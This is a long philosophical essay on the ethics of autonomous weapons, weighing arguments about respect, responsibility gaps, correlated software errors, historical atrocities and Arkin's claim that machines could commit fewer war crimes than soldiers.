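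Other philosophers think the wrong lies in the relationship between killer and killed. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, starts from Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to another person, even in war, we must aim at "him as a subject". A soldier who checks whether someone in his sights is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. If a weapon makes the choice, Sparrow suggests, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live, and this seems deeply disrespectful.

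Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. If the weapon is a tool, the relationship is between its victims and the officer who launched it. She doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. With a landmine, the victim's identity isn't even settled when someone lays it. If killing by these means can be respectful, killing by autonomous weapon can be too. He notes that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about mines and missiles.

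Sparrow therefore falls back on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation varies somewhat between societies. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. He argues that if most people see sending a robot to kill someone as degrading, then doing so is disrespectful, whatever the officer intends.

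This version doesn't apply to artillery and cruise missiles as long as the public accepts them, but it would also stop applying to autonomous weapons if the public got used to them. Sparrow admits that the appeal to convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. It also isn't clear whose opinion should count, since the possible insult is to the enemy soldier, who might prefer a machine that reliably recognised a white flag to a frightened young soldier who didn't.

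### What soldiers permit one another to do

Skerker and colleagues try to give Sparrow's intuition a firmer basis in the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they follow the rules, whichever side is in the right. They explain it through a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, which requires people to give up certain rights. A tourist, for example, gives up some of her freedom to the local police, so an officer who follows the rules doesn't wrong her by giving her orders. Soldiers similarly give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers and gain permission to attack them in return. This exchange is a model of what soldiers accept when they take on the role, not an agreement they actually sign.

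A person can give up such a right only to someone who can have duties. Skerker and colleagues think that having duties requires understanding what a life is worth, which comes from having projects of one's own and knowing that one will die. A weapon has neither, so soldiers cannot have given it permission to target them. An officer cannot pass his own permission on to the weapon either, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her papers may not send them to another firm. They conclude that everyone an autonomous weapon targets is an illegitimate target.

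On this view, soldiers need only be capable of acting for moral reasons, even if most of them don't act from good motives. This improves on the original objection because it avoids Young's point about ordinary troops, but it has awkward results. Skerker and colleagues say that armies would also wrong their enemies by sending sociopaths who enjoy killing. So an enemy soldier could be wronged because his attacker had an undiagnosed personality disorder.

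The account permits guns, artillery and long-range missiles because a person does the targeting. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can grasp the seriousness of what he is doing. Skerker and colleagues also grant that a weapon too crude to follow the moral rules of war is only a tool that a person uses to kill. This presumably includes ordinary landmines. So the account permits soldiers to kill one another with landmines, but not with a more discriminating device that can tell a rifle from a crutch.

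The comparison with the accountant can also be challenged. He isn't allowed to send the papers to another firm, but he may run them through tax software, and defenders of autonomous weapons think the weapon is like the software. Skerker and colleagues call its use "outsourcing", which assumes that it is like the other firm. They argue that a weapon could follow the rules as well as a soldier without being a moral agent, since faster reactions and better information might make up for its poor moral judgement. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the weapon is more than a very good tool.

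They want only to explain why many people find such weapons grotesque, and they don't expect to convince anyone who rejects the moral equality of combatants. In a footnote, they say that one of the three doesn't find death by robot more disturbing than death by terrorist.

### Killing by an agent without duties

The philosopher Linda Eggert begins by asking who violates a civilian's right to life when an autonomous weapon kills the civilian and no person is at fault. The question is hard because we normally say that someone violates a right by failing in a duty, and an autonomous weapon has no duties.

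Eggert considers three ways to avoid the problem and finds each unsatisfying. We could treat the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but this ignores that the civilian had a right somebody should have respected. We could say that rights violations don't require a moral agent, but that would imply that a falling boulder can violate rights. Or engineers could program the weapon to behave as if it had duties, but it would then behave correctly without understanding why its behaviour matters.

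Eggert calls the missing quality moral receptiveness. It includes noticing what matters morally, reasoning about conflicts between values, and wanting to get the decision right. She argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. This duty doesn't cover tasks like sorting recycling, which machines may do, but she thinks criminal sentencing might require a human being. She thinks we refuse to appoint psychopaths as judges for the same reason.

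This is probably the most promising of the three accounts, because it attributes the wrong to the people who delegate the decision, and they do have duties. The comparison with judges is imperfect, however. A defendant wants a judge who will listen to him and explain the sentence, but an enemy soldier gets no hearing whether a human sniper or a machine decides to kill him.

Eggert also identifies a problem for anyone who thinks the killer's reasons are what make a killing wrong. Suppose one pilot bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die. Another kills the same number of civilians deliberately, to spread terror. Many people think the second pilot acts worse because of what he intends. If a machine has no intentions, giving it the mission might seem to remove part of what makes terror bombing wrong. Eggert suggests avoiding this problem by focusing on the victims'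 rights, for instance with a rule that the weapon must never kill civilians.

A simpler answer is that the government that ordered the terror bombing had the bad intention. But this answer helps defenders of autonomous weapons. If a government's bad intention can make a machine's attack wrong, a commander's good intention should be able to supply the moral reason the machine lacks.

Eggert's duty doesn't rule out artillery or missiles, since someone with moral receptiveness chooses where they land. It doesn't directly rule out ordinary mines either, because the person who lays a mine isn't entrusting it with a judgement. But he has arranged for it to kill without any judgement, which is hardly better. To object to mines, Eggert would have to appeal to their victims' rights, and that objection would apply to an autonomous weapon only when it killed people who had such rights.

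### When the outcomes are equal

Suppose an army could send soldiers or machines on a mission, and expected the same deaths on every side either way. The argument from right reasons and Eggert's duty would both favour the soldiers, and it seems reasonable to let them break a tie.

True ties would be rare. If the two forces would kill equally well, the machines would usually be preferable because they don't risk the lives of the soldiers they replace. Strawser, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had argued in 2010 that a commander should not expose someone to lethal risk when a safer method would do equally well. Purves and colleagues find a similar argument for deploying autonomous weapons compelling.

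None of these philosophers says how many lives machines would have to save to outweigh the objection. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would wrongly kill 99. Someone who cares deeply about moral reasons might still choose the soldiers. If the machines would wrongly kill 80, choosing the soldiers would mean that 20 more civilians die so that the enemy's troops can be killed by people who understand what they are doing. Purves and colleagues, who accept that a significant reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection, would probably then choose the machines.

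## How many separate decisions become an atrocity

Comparing 100 wrongful deaths with 80 doesn't show how those deaths might be spread. Two forces can have the same expected number of wrongful killings even when only one risks killing thousands of innocent people in a single campaign.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose an army makes 10,000 lethal decisions, each about one person, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes no other more likely, the expected number of wrongful killings is

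10,000 × 0.01 = 100

The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

Now suppose that one piece of software makes all 10,000 decisions. There is a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. The average is still 100 wrongful killings, but any one campaign ends with either none or 10,000.

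| How the errors arise | Average wrongful killings | Standard deviation | Chance of none | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent decisions | 100 | 10 | Practically zero | More than 130 is very rare |
| 100 unrelated systems making 100 decisions each, each system with its own 1% chance of total failure | 100 | 100 | 37% | More than 500 is very rare |
| One system making all 10,000 decisions | 100 | 995 | 99% | 10,000 |

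The average civilian faces the same risk in every row, so someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer one row to another. The single system even has an advantage, since 99 campaigns in 100 would pass without a wrongful killing. But 10,000 deaths can empty a town and leave nobody to bring up the orphans, and they might also widen the war. That seems a good reason to treat the last row as worse, though we can't calculate how much worse.

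During testing, an army would notice a flaw that made every decision wrong. The dangerous kind appears only in the field, where a system with a perfect record starts making wrong decisions, perhaps because the enemy has changed uniforms or an engineer has sent out an update.

A shared flaw can also affect only one group of people. Suppose the software always mistakes a certain long-handled farm tool for a rifle, and 1 per cent of its decisions concern farmers carrying one. It will wrongly kill about 100 people, as in the first row, but all of them will be farmers from the same few valleys, which the overall error rate does not show. Soldiers might make the same mistake, but only about some of the farmers.

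### What makes errors shared, and what limits them

The simplest cause is that many weapons run the same software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, pointed out that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, so a hacker, an enemy trick or an unfamiliar environment could make them all fail at once. Different models can also share errors if developers train them on the same data. If most of the photographs labelled "fighter" show men in one kind of jacket, each model may learn to identify fighters by the jacket. Even unrelated models can share a threshold. When a headquarters lowers the certainty required for an attack, or the cutoff score in a system like Lavender, every unit starts attacking people it would previously have spared.

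Scharre contrasts this with human mistakes, which he calls idiosyncratic. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in exactly the same way. He is right about identical mistakes, but soldiers' errors aren't independent either. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller (2023) describes a study in which naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in a simulator. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and the experienced officers had the same biases as the trainees. Heller adds that pressure to agree is strongest in close-knit groups with forceful leaders, little time and an external threat, conditions found in most armies. A bad order also reaches every unit. If the correlation between soldiers' errors were only 0.01, the standard deviation in the example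 would rise from 10 to about 100, as in the table's middle row.

Scharre argues that the potential damage depends on how much a weapon can do before someone corrects it. The HARM, an anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person has to authorise each launch, so an operator who sees one go wrong can stop firing. A Harpy drone searches for much longer but can destroy only one wrong target. A reusable drone that chose its own targets could continue until it ran out of missiles. An army can therefore limit the harm without knowing what the flaw will be. If it sends out 200 drones with four missiles each and checks the results before reloading, a shared flaw can cause at most 800 wrong attacks.

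Another limit would require two different models to agree before a weapon fires. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the expected number of wrongful killings in 10,000 decisions falls from 100 to one. If the second model shares half of the first model's errors, the expected number is 50. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about the same individual, so it is possible to have models that make different errors.

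Systems bought from different companies may still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three rival companies' language models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Targeting software might behave differently from language models.

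*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what researchers count as independence, since two unrelated models may both fail because some questions are hard. The reason for a shared failure matters to an engineer, though not to the person both models misjudge. If both models learned the same error, new training data might make their mistakes differ, but if a man is hard to identify from the air, the weapon needs another source of information about him.

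### Orderly killing in history

Arkin and others expect machines to behave better than soldiers because machines don't feel rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz reply in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that much of the worst killing in history was calm and procedural. In the Boer War, British troops cleared the countryside in drives "organised like a sporting shoot", with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps, the SS sorted prisoners by coloured triangles sewn to their uniforms.

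To explain how ordinary people came to take part in mass killing, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. When somebody in authority approves the violence, people feel less need to judge it for themselves. When the violence becomes routine, they concentrate on their own small task and have fewer occasions to ask what that task is for. Once they stop seeing the victims as human, their usual restraints no longer apply.

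Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to reproduce all three. Operators tend to defer to software, which takes on some of a superior officer's authority. Programmers, commanders and operators each handle part of the killing, so responsibility spreads among them. The target becomes a pattern in data. Something similar had already happened in the US drone programme, where, according to an intelligence source, analysts following a man would stop using his name and think of him as a "selector".

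The Nazi comparison is weak in one important respect. The camps existed to kill innocent people, so sorting prisoners by triangle with perfect accuracy would have made nothing better. An army that sends a weapon against enemy fighters needs accurate sorting to keep everyone else alive. Hospitals also put people into categories and divide work into routines. Categories and routines may help explain how so many people could take part in genocide, but they don't explain why a government wanted it. Renic and Schwarz write that violence by autonomous weapons "is not morally close" to the mass killings of the twentieth century. They use the camps to show the process at its most extreme.

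Vietnam is a better comparison, because killing enemy fighters was a lawful aim. Under Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, the army measured progress by counting bodies. Soldiers could treat almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy, and the count rewarded units for killing them. The drone programme also began with a narrow category, confirmed terrorists at the highest level, and later widened it. Barack Obama said in 2020 that its machinery had "started becoming too easy".

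In both cases the procedure continued while the category it applied grew looser. An autonomous weapon would apply a loose category to everyone it found, with no soldier present who might refuse. But it would also apply a strict category consistently, which the US Army in Vietnam failed to do. This history therefore gives more reason to worry about who sets the category, and what their superiors reward, than about the weapon's lack of feeling.

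Renic and Schwarz could answer that people set looser target categories when they are further from the killing. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that they never explain why machines with no conception of the value of life would make war more violent. Kelman's work offers part of an explanation, since it concerns the people who launch the weapons. It is less clear that autonomous weapons would weaken those people's restraint more than bombers and artillery already have. The comparison is most worrying when a government wants a massacre, because with autonomous weapons it would need fewer willing people to carry one out.

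### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

When many people each do a small part of the killing, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its example, an autonomous aircraft correctly identifies a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender, but bombs them anyway. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

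Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and if it learns from experience, they couldn't predict or control what it did. He compares them to the parents of a grown child. The commander gave orders, but the orders didn't determine the aircraft's choice. The aircraft did choose, but Sparrow thinks that blame makes sense only if punishment does, and that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

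He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If nobody can be, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, even in a just war, but he objects to a weapon whose killings would typically have this result.

The commander is the obvious candidate for blame, because he accepts the risk when he launches the weapon, as he does with artillery that may miss. Sparrow agrees that this comparison may be close enough if "autonomous" just means unpredictable. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, but admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise is somewhat mysterious. His responsibility gap depends on a machine being enough of an agent to relieve the commander of blame but not enough of one to be blamed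 itself. He gives child soldiers as an example of agents in that position.

### Negligence, and the deaths a standard allows

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, turn the example of child soldiers against him. When children abducted and armed by the Lord's Resistance Army kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is only nearly competent to use it, and the same would apply to arming a nearly competent robot.

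Schieman makes a similar point in *The Soldier's Share* with a crime from the Iraq war. Steven Green and three other American soldiers left their post to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green also shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record when he enlisted. At a mental health screening he had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his superiors still kept him on duty. Schieman thinks his superiors share the blame, though this doesn't reduce Green's, and that commanders who field an unfit weapon would be to blame in the same way. This argument works when there were warnings, but it doesn't settle who is to blame when the weapon had passed every reasonable test.

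Simpson and Müller answer that case by comparing weapons to bridges. Regulators decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard and drivers obey the weight limit. If any of them fails to do so, that person is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Similarly, they think a standard might permit a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths. They require that the weapon expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

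So they accept a gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible. However, their standard of one civilian per 100 combatants is almost the same as the rate in the invented campaign, and all three rows of the table would meet it on average. So regulators would also have to limit how many people a single flaw could kill.

Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that a commander would usually escape prosecution for killings by a robot, because command responsibility applies when he knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime. A robot has no mental state, so it cannot commit a crime. States could make commanders or manufacturers liable without fault, which would give victims' families someone to sue. But as Simpson and Müller note, legal liability doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

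Human soldiers also leave gaps in responsibility, because there may be nobody to blame when a soldier kills someone through a reasonable mistake on the information he has. Renic and Schwarz cite a study finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Müller goes further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claiming that autonomous weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Sparrow's argument therefore works only if the gap is larger with machines, or different in kind. One difference is that an honest mistake in shared software could kill thousands of people, rather than the few that a soldier's honest mistake normally kills.

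### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that responsibility gaps can be good when every option leaves a moral obligation unmet, such as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make these choices suffer for it, and others often blame them unfairly. A machine could make the choice without suffering, provided we accept that nobody has to answer for the result.

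Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he doesn't apply it to weapons. Some strikes might be tragic choices, such as destroying a rocket launcher to save many people when doing so would kill a child next door. But killing a farmer because software mistook his tool for a rifle isn't a tragic choice, because nothing of value depended on his death. Danaher's argument therefore doesn't cover such errors, which are what make scale frightening.

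Removing the burden could also let people use machines to hide their own part in a harm. Danaher considers this worry and recommends open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice. Armies keep much of their targeting secret, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a commander had delegated a choice because it was tragic or only because it was embarrassing.

### Atrocity or disaster

Suppose the software kills 10,000 innocent people. Claudia Card's definition of evil requires a culpable or inexcusable wrong behind the harm. If the engineers, testers and commanders were all careful, the killing looks more like a bridge collapse than an atrocity.

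But the wrong may lie in the government's decision to field the weapons and its choice of how many. Even if nobody could have found the flaw, the government could have estimated how many people identical weapons would kill before someone stopped them. If it set no limit on that number, "atrocity" seems the right word even if every engineer was blameless. The decision would have been just as reckless if the flaw had never appeared, though nobody would then have called it an atrocity.

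How long the killing lasts also matters. If the weapons did all their killing in a few minutes, despite sensible limits, "disaster" might be accurate. If they took ten days, someone would have received reports of dead farmers by the second or third day. Officers who then let the attacks continue would be tolerating the harm, which Card counts as a way of doing evil, so a mass killing that began as a disaster could become an atrocity without any change in the software.

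Even if the event were called a disaster, the army would still have obligations to the survivors. Simpson and Müller draw a comparison with a drug company that sells a useful medicine with rare, serious side effects. The company may have done nothing wrong and still owe compensation to the patients it harms.

### Correcting the flaw everywhere at once

Proponents of autonomous weapons can reply that a shared flaw is easier to correct than independent mistakes. A hundred independent mistakes by soldiers may have a hundred causes, and retraining one soldier does little to prevent the others' mistakes. If the weapons keep logs, investigators can find the single cause of a shared flaw, and engineers can correct every weapon at the same time. In the example, discovering the flaw after 100 decisions would cut the expected number of wrongful killings from 100 to 1 (0.01 × 100). Heller argues more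 broadly that militaries are far more likely to find ways of improving their weapons than their soldiers.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on somebody noticing. A log records the software's classification. If a farmer was labelled "combatant, 97 per cent", his entry looks the same as a real fighter's, just as the school at Minab looked like a naval building in the database. Investigators would need other evidence about who died, often from territory the enemy controls. Continuing the exchange with Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that the data behind such systems is likely to be incomplete or wrong, which would also make the logs less useful.

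Renic and Schwarz also warned in 2023 that people will often die in the course of improving these weapons, and that frequent updates make the weapons harder to verify. If engineers send a correction to every weapon at once, any mistake in it becomes a new shared flaw. They could try it on a few weapons first, but the army would have to stop using the others in the meantime or keep using them despite the known flaw.

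## The case that machines would commit fewer wrongs than soldiers

A flaw that every weapon shares matters less if the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin thinks one day they could. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he wrote that no machine would be perfectly ethical in battle, but that he was convinced machines could behave more ethically than soldiers. He compares them with real soldiers, who sometimes kill out of fear, anger or revenge.

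### Why a machine might do better

Arkin's simplest reason is that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a stranger reach into his coat may die if he waits to find out why. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only a machine if the man pulled out a grenade.

Machines also don't panic, and they need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment". In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer system showed it climbing. Arkin expects future machines to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources more quickly. Machines working alongside soldiers could also watch for abuses and report them.

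More information doesn't always help. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a program that recommended safe routes for American convoys in Iraq. It recommended a road where attackers then killed US soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was too dangerous, so the program had no recent attacks on record there and rated it safe. Anyone who had spent a few months in the area would probably have known the road was dangerous.

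Most of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons don't require a machine to choose whom to kill. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable, and its operator can wait just as long before firing. Soldiers can use better sensors, and cameras can record abuses without being attached to weapons. Autonomy mainly adds speed, the ability to work without a radio link, and freedom from the operator's emotions. Arkin should therefore compare his machine not only with a frightened infantryman but also with a drone pilot, whose conduct would be harder to improve on.

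Arkin answers that people have abused drones too, and that distance causes "numbed killing", in which the person firing can pretend that nobody is dying. The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, reports a student's suggestion that if remote warfare dehumanises the operator, armies should remove the operator. Howard doubts that remote warfare has this effect. Drone crews may watch a target for hours and see his wife and children, and he thinks this partly explains their high reported rates of post-traumatic stress.

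### What troops in Iraq told the US Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), and its main task was to assess the troops' mental health and care. It gave questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, the Sun Journal reported. The commander in Iraq had asked for questions about ethics. In answering them, respondents reported how often they had done certain things, from "never" to "five or more times", and whether they agreed with statements such as "All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect."

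Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give these results for the soldiers:

| Answer | Share of soldiers |
|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% |
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% |
| Said members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% |
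| Said members of their unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% |

The attitudes were worse. Arkin reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The Sun Journal reported that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Confusion was part of the problem, as about three in ten said they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond.

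The published figures don't match perfectly. Arkin's list implies that 55 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, but Warner and colleagues give 44 per cent. Arkin also lists about 10 per cent of troops as having damaged property or hit someone, while Warner and colleagues give 13 per cent of soldiers for property damage alone. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they mean that differences of a few points are unreliable.

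Howard overstates the survey's findings when he calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted "staggering". The questions about conduct covered insults, property, hitting or kicking, and the rules of engagement, but not whether anyone had killed a civilian, which is the wrong that an autonomous weapon is supposed to prevent. The attitudes are even weaker evidence. A follow-up survey, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), warned that nobody had validated the questions and that attitudes have only a weak direct link to behaviour. However, people tend to understate their own misconduct, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

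The survey gives better support to Arkin's explanation of why soldiers misbehave. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. In the follow-up survey, an estimated 19 per cent of junior soldiers with signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 10 per cent of those without, after adjusting for time spent outside the base. In one brigade, Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and that post-traumatic stress added nothing to the prediction once they controlled for combat. Whether psychological distress or combat itself leads to misconduct, a machine has an advantage because it does not want revenge when a bomb destroys the vehicle in front.

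But soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues tested a 60-to-90-minute training session in which officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and led a discussion. They compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 from the same brigade surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

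There was no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their commanders wanted. Still, if even half of the improvement was real, an afternoon of films achieved a fair amount of the reduction in wrongdoing that Arkin hopes to get from robots. Machines should therefore have to commit fewer wrongs than soldiers who have had the training.

### Wrongs that begin with orders or mistakes

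Arkin lists several explanations for war crimes. Machines would not seek revenge for dead friends, enjoy killing, or lose their tempers. But his list also includes unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to define, and pressure to produce a high body count. All of these would affect a machine through its instructions.

He also lists reasons for killing civilians, including ethnic cleansing, punishing a population and removing people who might fight later. Arkin says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true of the software, but a government that thinks this way could build its policy into the target profile. Howard concedes that other armies might build weapons that fire by default.

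Many wrongful killings involve neither hatred nor policy. Renic and Schwarz report that misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, so it may matter as much as rage. This could support Arkin's argument if machines learn to recognise people better than soldiers do, but removing emotion would still leave much of the problem unsolved.

Arkin counts soldiers' reluctance to shoot as a human failing, but it seems rather like a virtue. He cites an army study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed those figures. But if many soldiers are reluctant to shoot, replacing them with machines would kill more enemy soldiers. Those deaths may be lawful, in which case a count of legal violations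 would not include them.

### Rules applied without favour

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh sees impartiality as the main attraction of machines. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), he argues that the rule of law means applying principles to everyone alike, which people do badly because they are biased, tired and weak-willed. The people designing the machines would be fallible too, but they could take their time and have colleagues and interest groups check their work.

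MacIntosh's best example is a civil war. A foreign government wants to help one side but fears that side's fighters will use donated weapons to take revenge on a religious minority. He suggests that the government instead send autonomous weapons it has programmed. These would fight the war without attacking the minority, which might make a lasting peace more likely.

This is attractive if the foreign government is fairer than its allies. But if that government programs the weapons to treat every armed man in the minority's villages as an insurgent, they will apply that rule without bias and the minority will still suffer. MacIntosh also says that low-level skills such as recognising objects are the hardest to automate, and choosing a target depends on them. He accepts that his case is easier to make if law consists of clear rules than if it is a continuing argument about how to interpret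 them. The law on proportionality seems closer to a continuing argument.

Howard gives a real case in which reliable obedience might have helped. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard says that a drone with Arkin's ethical governor would not have fired on its own, because its instructions would normally include the coordinates of hospitals. But the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites. A drone launched in the same hurry might not have had the list either. Engineers could prevent this by programming the drone not to take off without one. Unlike soldiers, who skip such steps under pressure, the drone would skip this one only if somebody overrode it.

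Howard agrees with critics that nobody can write a rule for every situation. He and others are therefore working on machines that would combine rules with moral habits, which a neural network would learn from experience, much as children do. He calls such autonomous systems "virtuous". Arkin objects that people could not reliably predict what such a network would do or get a proper justification from it. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and usually invent their justifications afterwards.

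That is a fair reply about any one soldier. But an army can watch a recruit for months before giving him much responsibility. If he has learned something terrible, the rest of his company probably hasn't learned exactly the same thing, whereas every copy of a network would have.

### Sparing soldiers, and the cost of refusing

The philosopher Erich Riesen sets a lower standard than Arkin. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, his post on the Blog of the APA, starts from Strawser's principle that armies should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and extends it to psychological harm and the risk of becoming blameworthy. Riesen thinks a state fighting a just war would have strong reasons to use an autonomous weapon that followed the laws of war as well as the average human-operated drone, even if it saved no additional civilians. He concludes only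 that states should continue developing the weapons, and leaves open whether other objections should stop their use.

Riesen thinks the weapons would spread blame among designers, testers, regulators and commanders, and that this would be an improvement. He compares blame to pain. He says the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, so it is better for 100 people to suffer one unit each than for one person to suffer 100. If badness equaled the square of intensity, for example, one person's 100 units would count as 10,000, while 100 people's single units would count as 100 in total.

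But the prospect of blame also makes people careful. Riesen concedes that sharing responsibility might make a drone pilot behave worse, but says it would not affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. He is right once the weapon is in the air, but people first have to decide how long to test it and whether to launch it over a town. Someone who expects a hundredth of the blame may check less before making those decisions.

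Riesen's second argument concerns the people being targeted. Since no one dies when a robot is destroyed, an army could require it to be more certain before firing, or to use non-lethal force. He mentions John Canning's proposal for a machine that attacks weapons instead of people, so that a civilian who keeps a rifle for protection would lose only the rifle. Riesen acknowledges that remotely controlled vehicles offer the same benefit, so his case for autonomy over remote control depends mostly on what it spares the operators.

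A newer argument, from Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, is that a commander who refuses artificial intelligence that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands". If he chooses a less discriminating human process because it feels morally safer, he accepts deaths he could have avoided.

This argument is hard to dispute when the commander knows that the system would spare civilians. But Filler describes the rejected system as "less proven", so a commander can't be sure it is more accurate. He also thinks a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands, and he rejects the claim that consistency makes machines morally superior. His argument therefore supports using well-tested software, and a commander might satisfy it by having a program search for civilians while a person decides whether to attack.

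### Twenty per cent against five

Danaher's invented comparison illustrates the humanitarian argument. A soldier attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine does so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 200 mistakes and the machine 50. If each mistake kills one person, using the machine instead of the soldier saves 150 lives.

That result depends on more than the error rate:

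wrongful deaths = attacks × share on the wrong target × deaths per wrong attack

| | Attacks | Share on the wrong target | Deaths per wrong attack | Wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| Machines, used in the same way | 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 50 |
| Machines with rarer but graver errors | 1,000 | 5% | 6 | 300 |
| Machines, used ten times as often | 10,000 | 5% | 1 | 500 |
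| Machines, used twice as often, with graver errors | 2,000 | 5% | 3 | 300 |

The machine's error rate is a quarter of the soldier's, so it loses its advantage once the factor by which attacks increase, multiplied by the factor by which deaths per mistake increase, exceeds four. In the last row, attacks double and deaths per mistake triple, so the product is six.

Machines could quite plausibly make graver errors than soldiers. A soldier who fires at a wedding party may stop when he hears children screaming. A weapon that has classified the whole party as fighters may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, unless its designers have programmed it to treat screaming as a reason to stop.

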